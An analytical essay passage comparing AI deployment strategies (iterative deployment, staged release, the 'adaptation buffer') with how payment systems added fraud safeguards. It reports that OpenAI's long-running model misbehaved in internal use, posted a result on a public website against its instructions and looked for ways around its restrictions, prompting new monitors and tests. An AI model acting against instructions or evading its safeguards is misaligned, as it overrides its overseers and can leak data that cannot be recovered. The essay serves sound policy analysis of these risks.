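OpenAI used to expect advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it withheld the full GPT-2 at first. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI says it now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and that experience with each one helps make the next safer. The company calls releasing systems this way iterative deployment. It argues that people also need time to get used to AI, and that they benefit from the models in the meantime.

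Instant payments support the claim that some harms appear only once a system is in use, since India's pilot was unlikely to reveal how "digital arrest" gangs would use UPI. British losses fell under the refund rule, which suggests that safeguards added after launch can work, at least for a time.

OpenAI's best example is its long-running model. When staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added the monitor. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and later reduced unnecessary interruptions.

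But the users were OpenAI's own employees, under monitoring, so the episode is better evidence for a small first stage than for an early public launch. OpenAI also assessed its own work. Even the small stage didn't contain everything, because the model posted a result on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement to a training technique, but private data would have been just as hard to get back.

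Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, raised another objection to the company's 2025 statement, arguing that it favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). British scam victims waited eight years for compulsory refunds after the payments regulator applied a similar standard in 2016. OpenAI accepts that some risks may become unacceptable, in which case it might limit a model to trusted users or release only the tools the model has produced.

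### Why wait?

Early users suffer the harm that others learn from. Victims of authorised scams in Britain had no general legal right to a refund for the first sixteen years of Faster Payments. *Agentic Commerce*, a personal essay by Hand, a director at the US organisation Consumer Reports, argues that regulators act only after people have suffered harm, often on a large scale, and that companies should build in protection from the start.

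Brookings' *AI needs more regulation, not less* made a similar argument in 2020, using credit cards. In the early 1970s, card companies charged customers for fraud on lost and stolen cards. Congress limited these charges in 1974. The card networks could no longer pass on the losses, so they built one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to spot unusual spending. Brookings presents this as an example of regulating a technology early, but by its own account customers were already paying for fraud when the law arrived, so it is an example of a safeguard successfully added after launch.

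A US law of 1978 is a better example of early protection. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade group, credits it with giving people the confidence to use electronic payments while they were still new. But the law protected customers against unauthorised transfers, so it did not cover most of the scams that spread on Zelle four decades later. Early rules may also need to be changed later. Unlike the operators of the eight payment systems, an AI developer could promise compensation for defined losses from the first day, which would let it release early without leaving victims to bear the whole cost.

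Users also resist added friction once they are used to a fast service, and India has reportedly dropped its compulsory delay. OpenAI's monitor started strict and interrupted people less as the company learned, which is easier because few users complain when a service becomes more convenient. A strict launch therefore probably leaves more room for correction than a loose one, but it inconveniences honest users, such as the biologists whose questions Fable 5 passed to an older model.

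The most serious reason to wait is that some harms, such as an epidemic, can't be undone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anybody can buy it, so governments need to be able to test such models before release. Payment systems can tolerate a steady rate of loss. That approach also suits AI harms such as scams and faulty summaries, but not an event that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

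### How long do defenders have?

Keeping a dangerous ability away from everyone forever may be impossible. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people will be able to do it. They argue that society should also adapt by making harmful uses harder, blocking the harm when somebody tries, and limiting the damage afterwards. In payments, prosecuting people who recruit money mules makes fraud harder, name checks can block it, and refunds limit the damage.

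They recommend staged release partly because it gives society time to do this. They also recommend checking whether each measure works. They warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between learning that the best models can do something dangerous and the day when almost anybody can do it. She notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a powerful gaming chip within a couple of years. In her view, governments should use this time to strengthen infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare vaccines. Toner accepts modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, but considers permanent restriction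 ineffective and a threat to freedom.

Project Glasswing put this idea into practice by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding software flaws in about six months. The payment record suggests how little a regulator can do in that time:

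| Control | What the clock measures | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's R$15,000 cap | From the first theft to the cap | About 2 months |
| UK refund requirement | From the change in the law to the start of refunds | 15 months |
| Brazil's tracing of stolen money | From the start of design to full operation | 23 months |

Only the cap would have been introduced within six months. Software companies can repair their products much faster than this, but hospitals and power companies still have to install the repairs. Any control that needs a new law or a new shared system would have to be well under way before the model is released.

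Later writers have mostly argued about how to use the buffer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to restrict models may draw money and political attention away from fixing vulnerable systems. Under *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), whether a release is acceptable depends partly on how prepared the receiving society is, so the same model might be too risky this year and tolerable later. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) aims to measure that preparedness. Without such a measure, a developer can always claim that people have had enough time to adapt.

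Toner admits that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, and leaves out the danger that people lose control of an AI system altogether. Payments offer little guidance on that danger either, because Pix does not look for ways around its own controls, as criminals do. OpenAI's long-running model looked for ways around its restrictions, so its developers had to design safeguards against the system they were repairing as well as the people who might misuse it.
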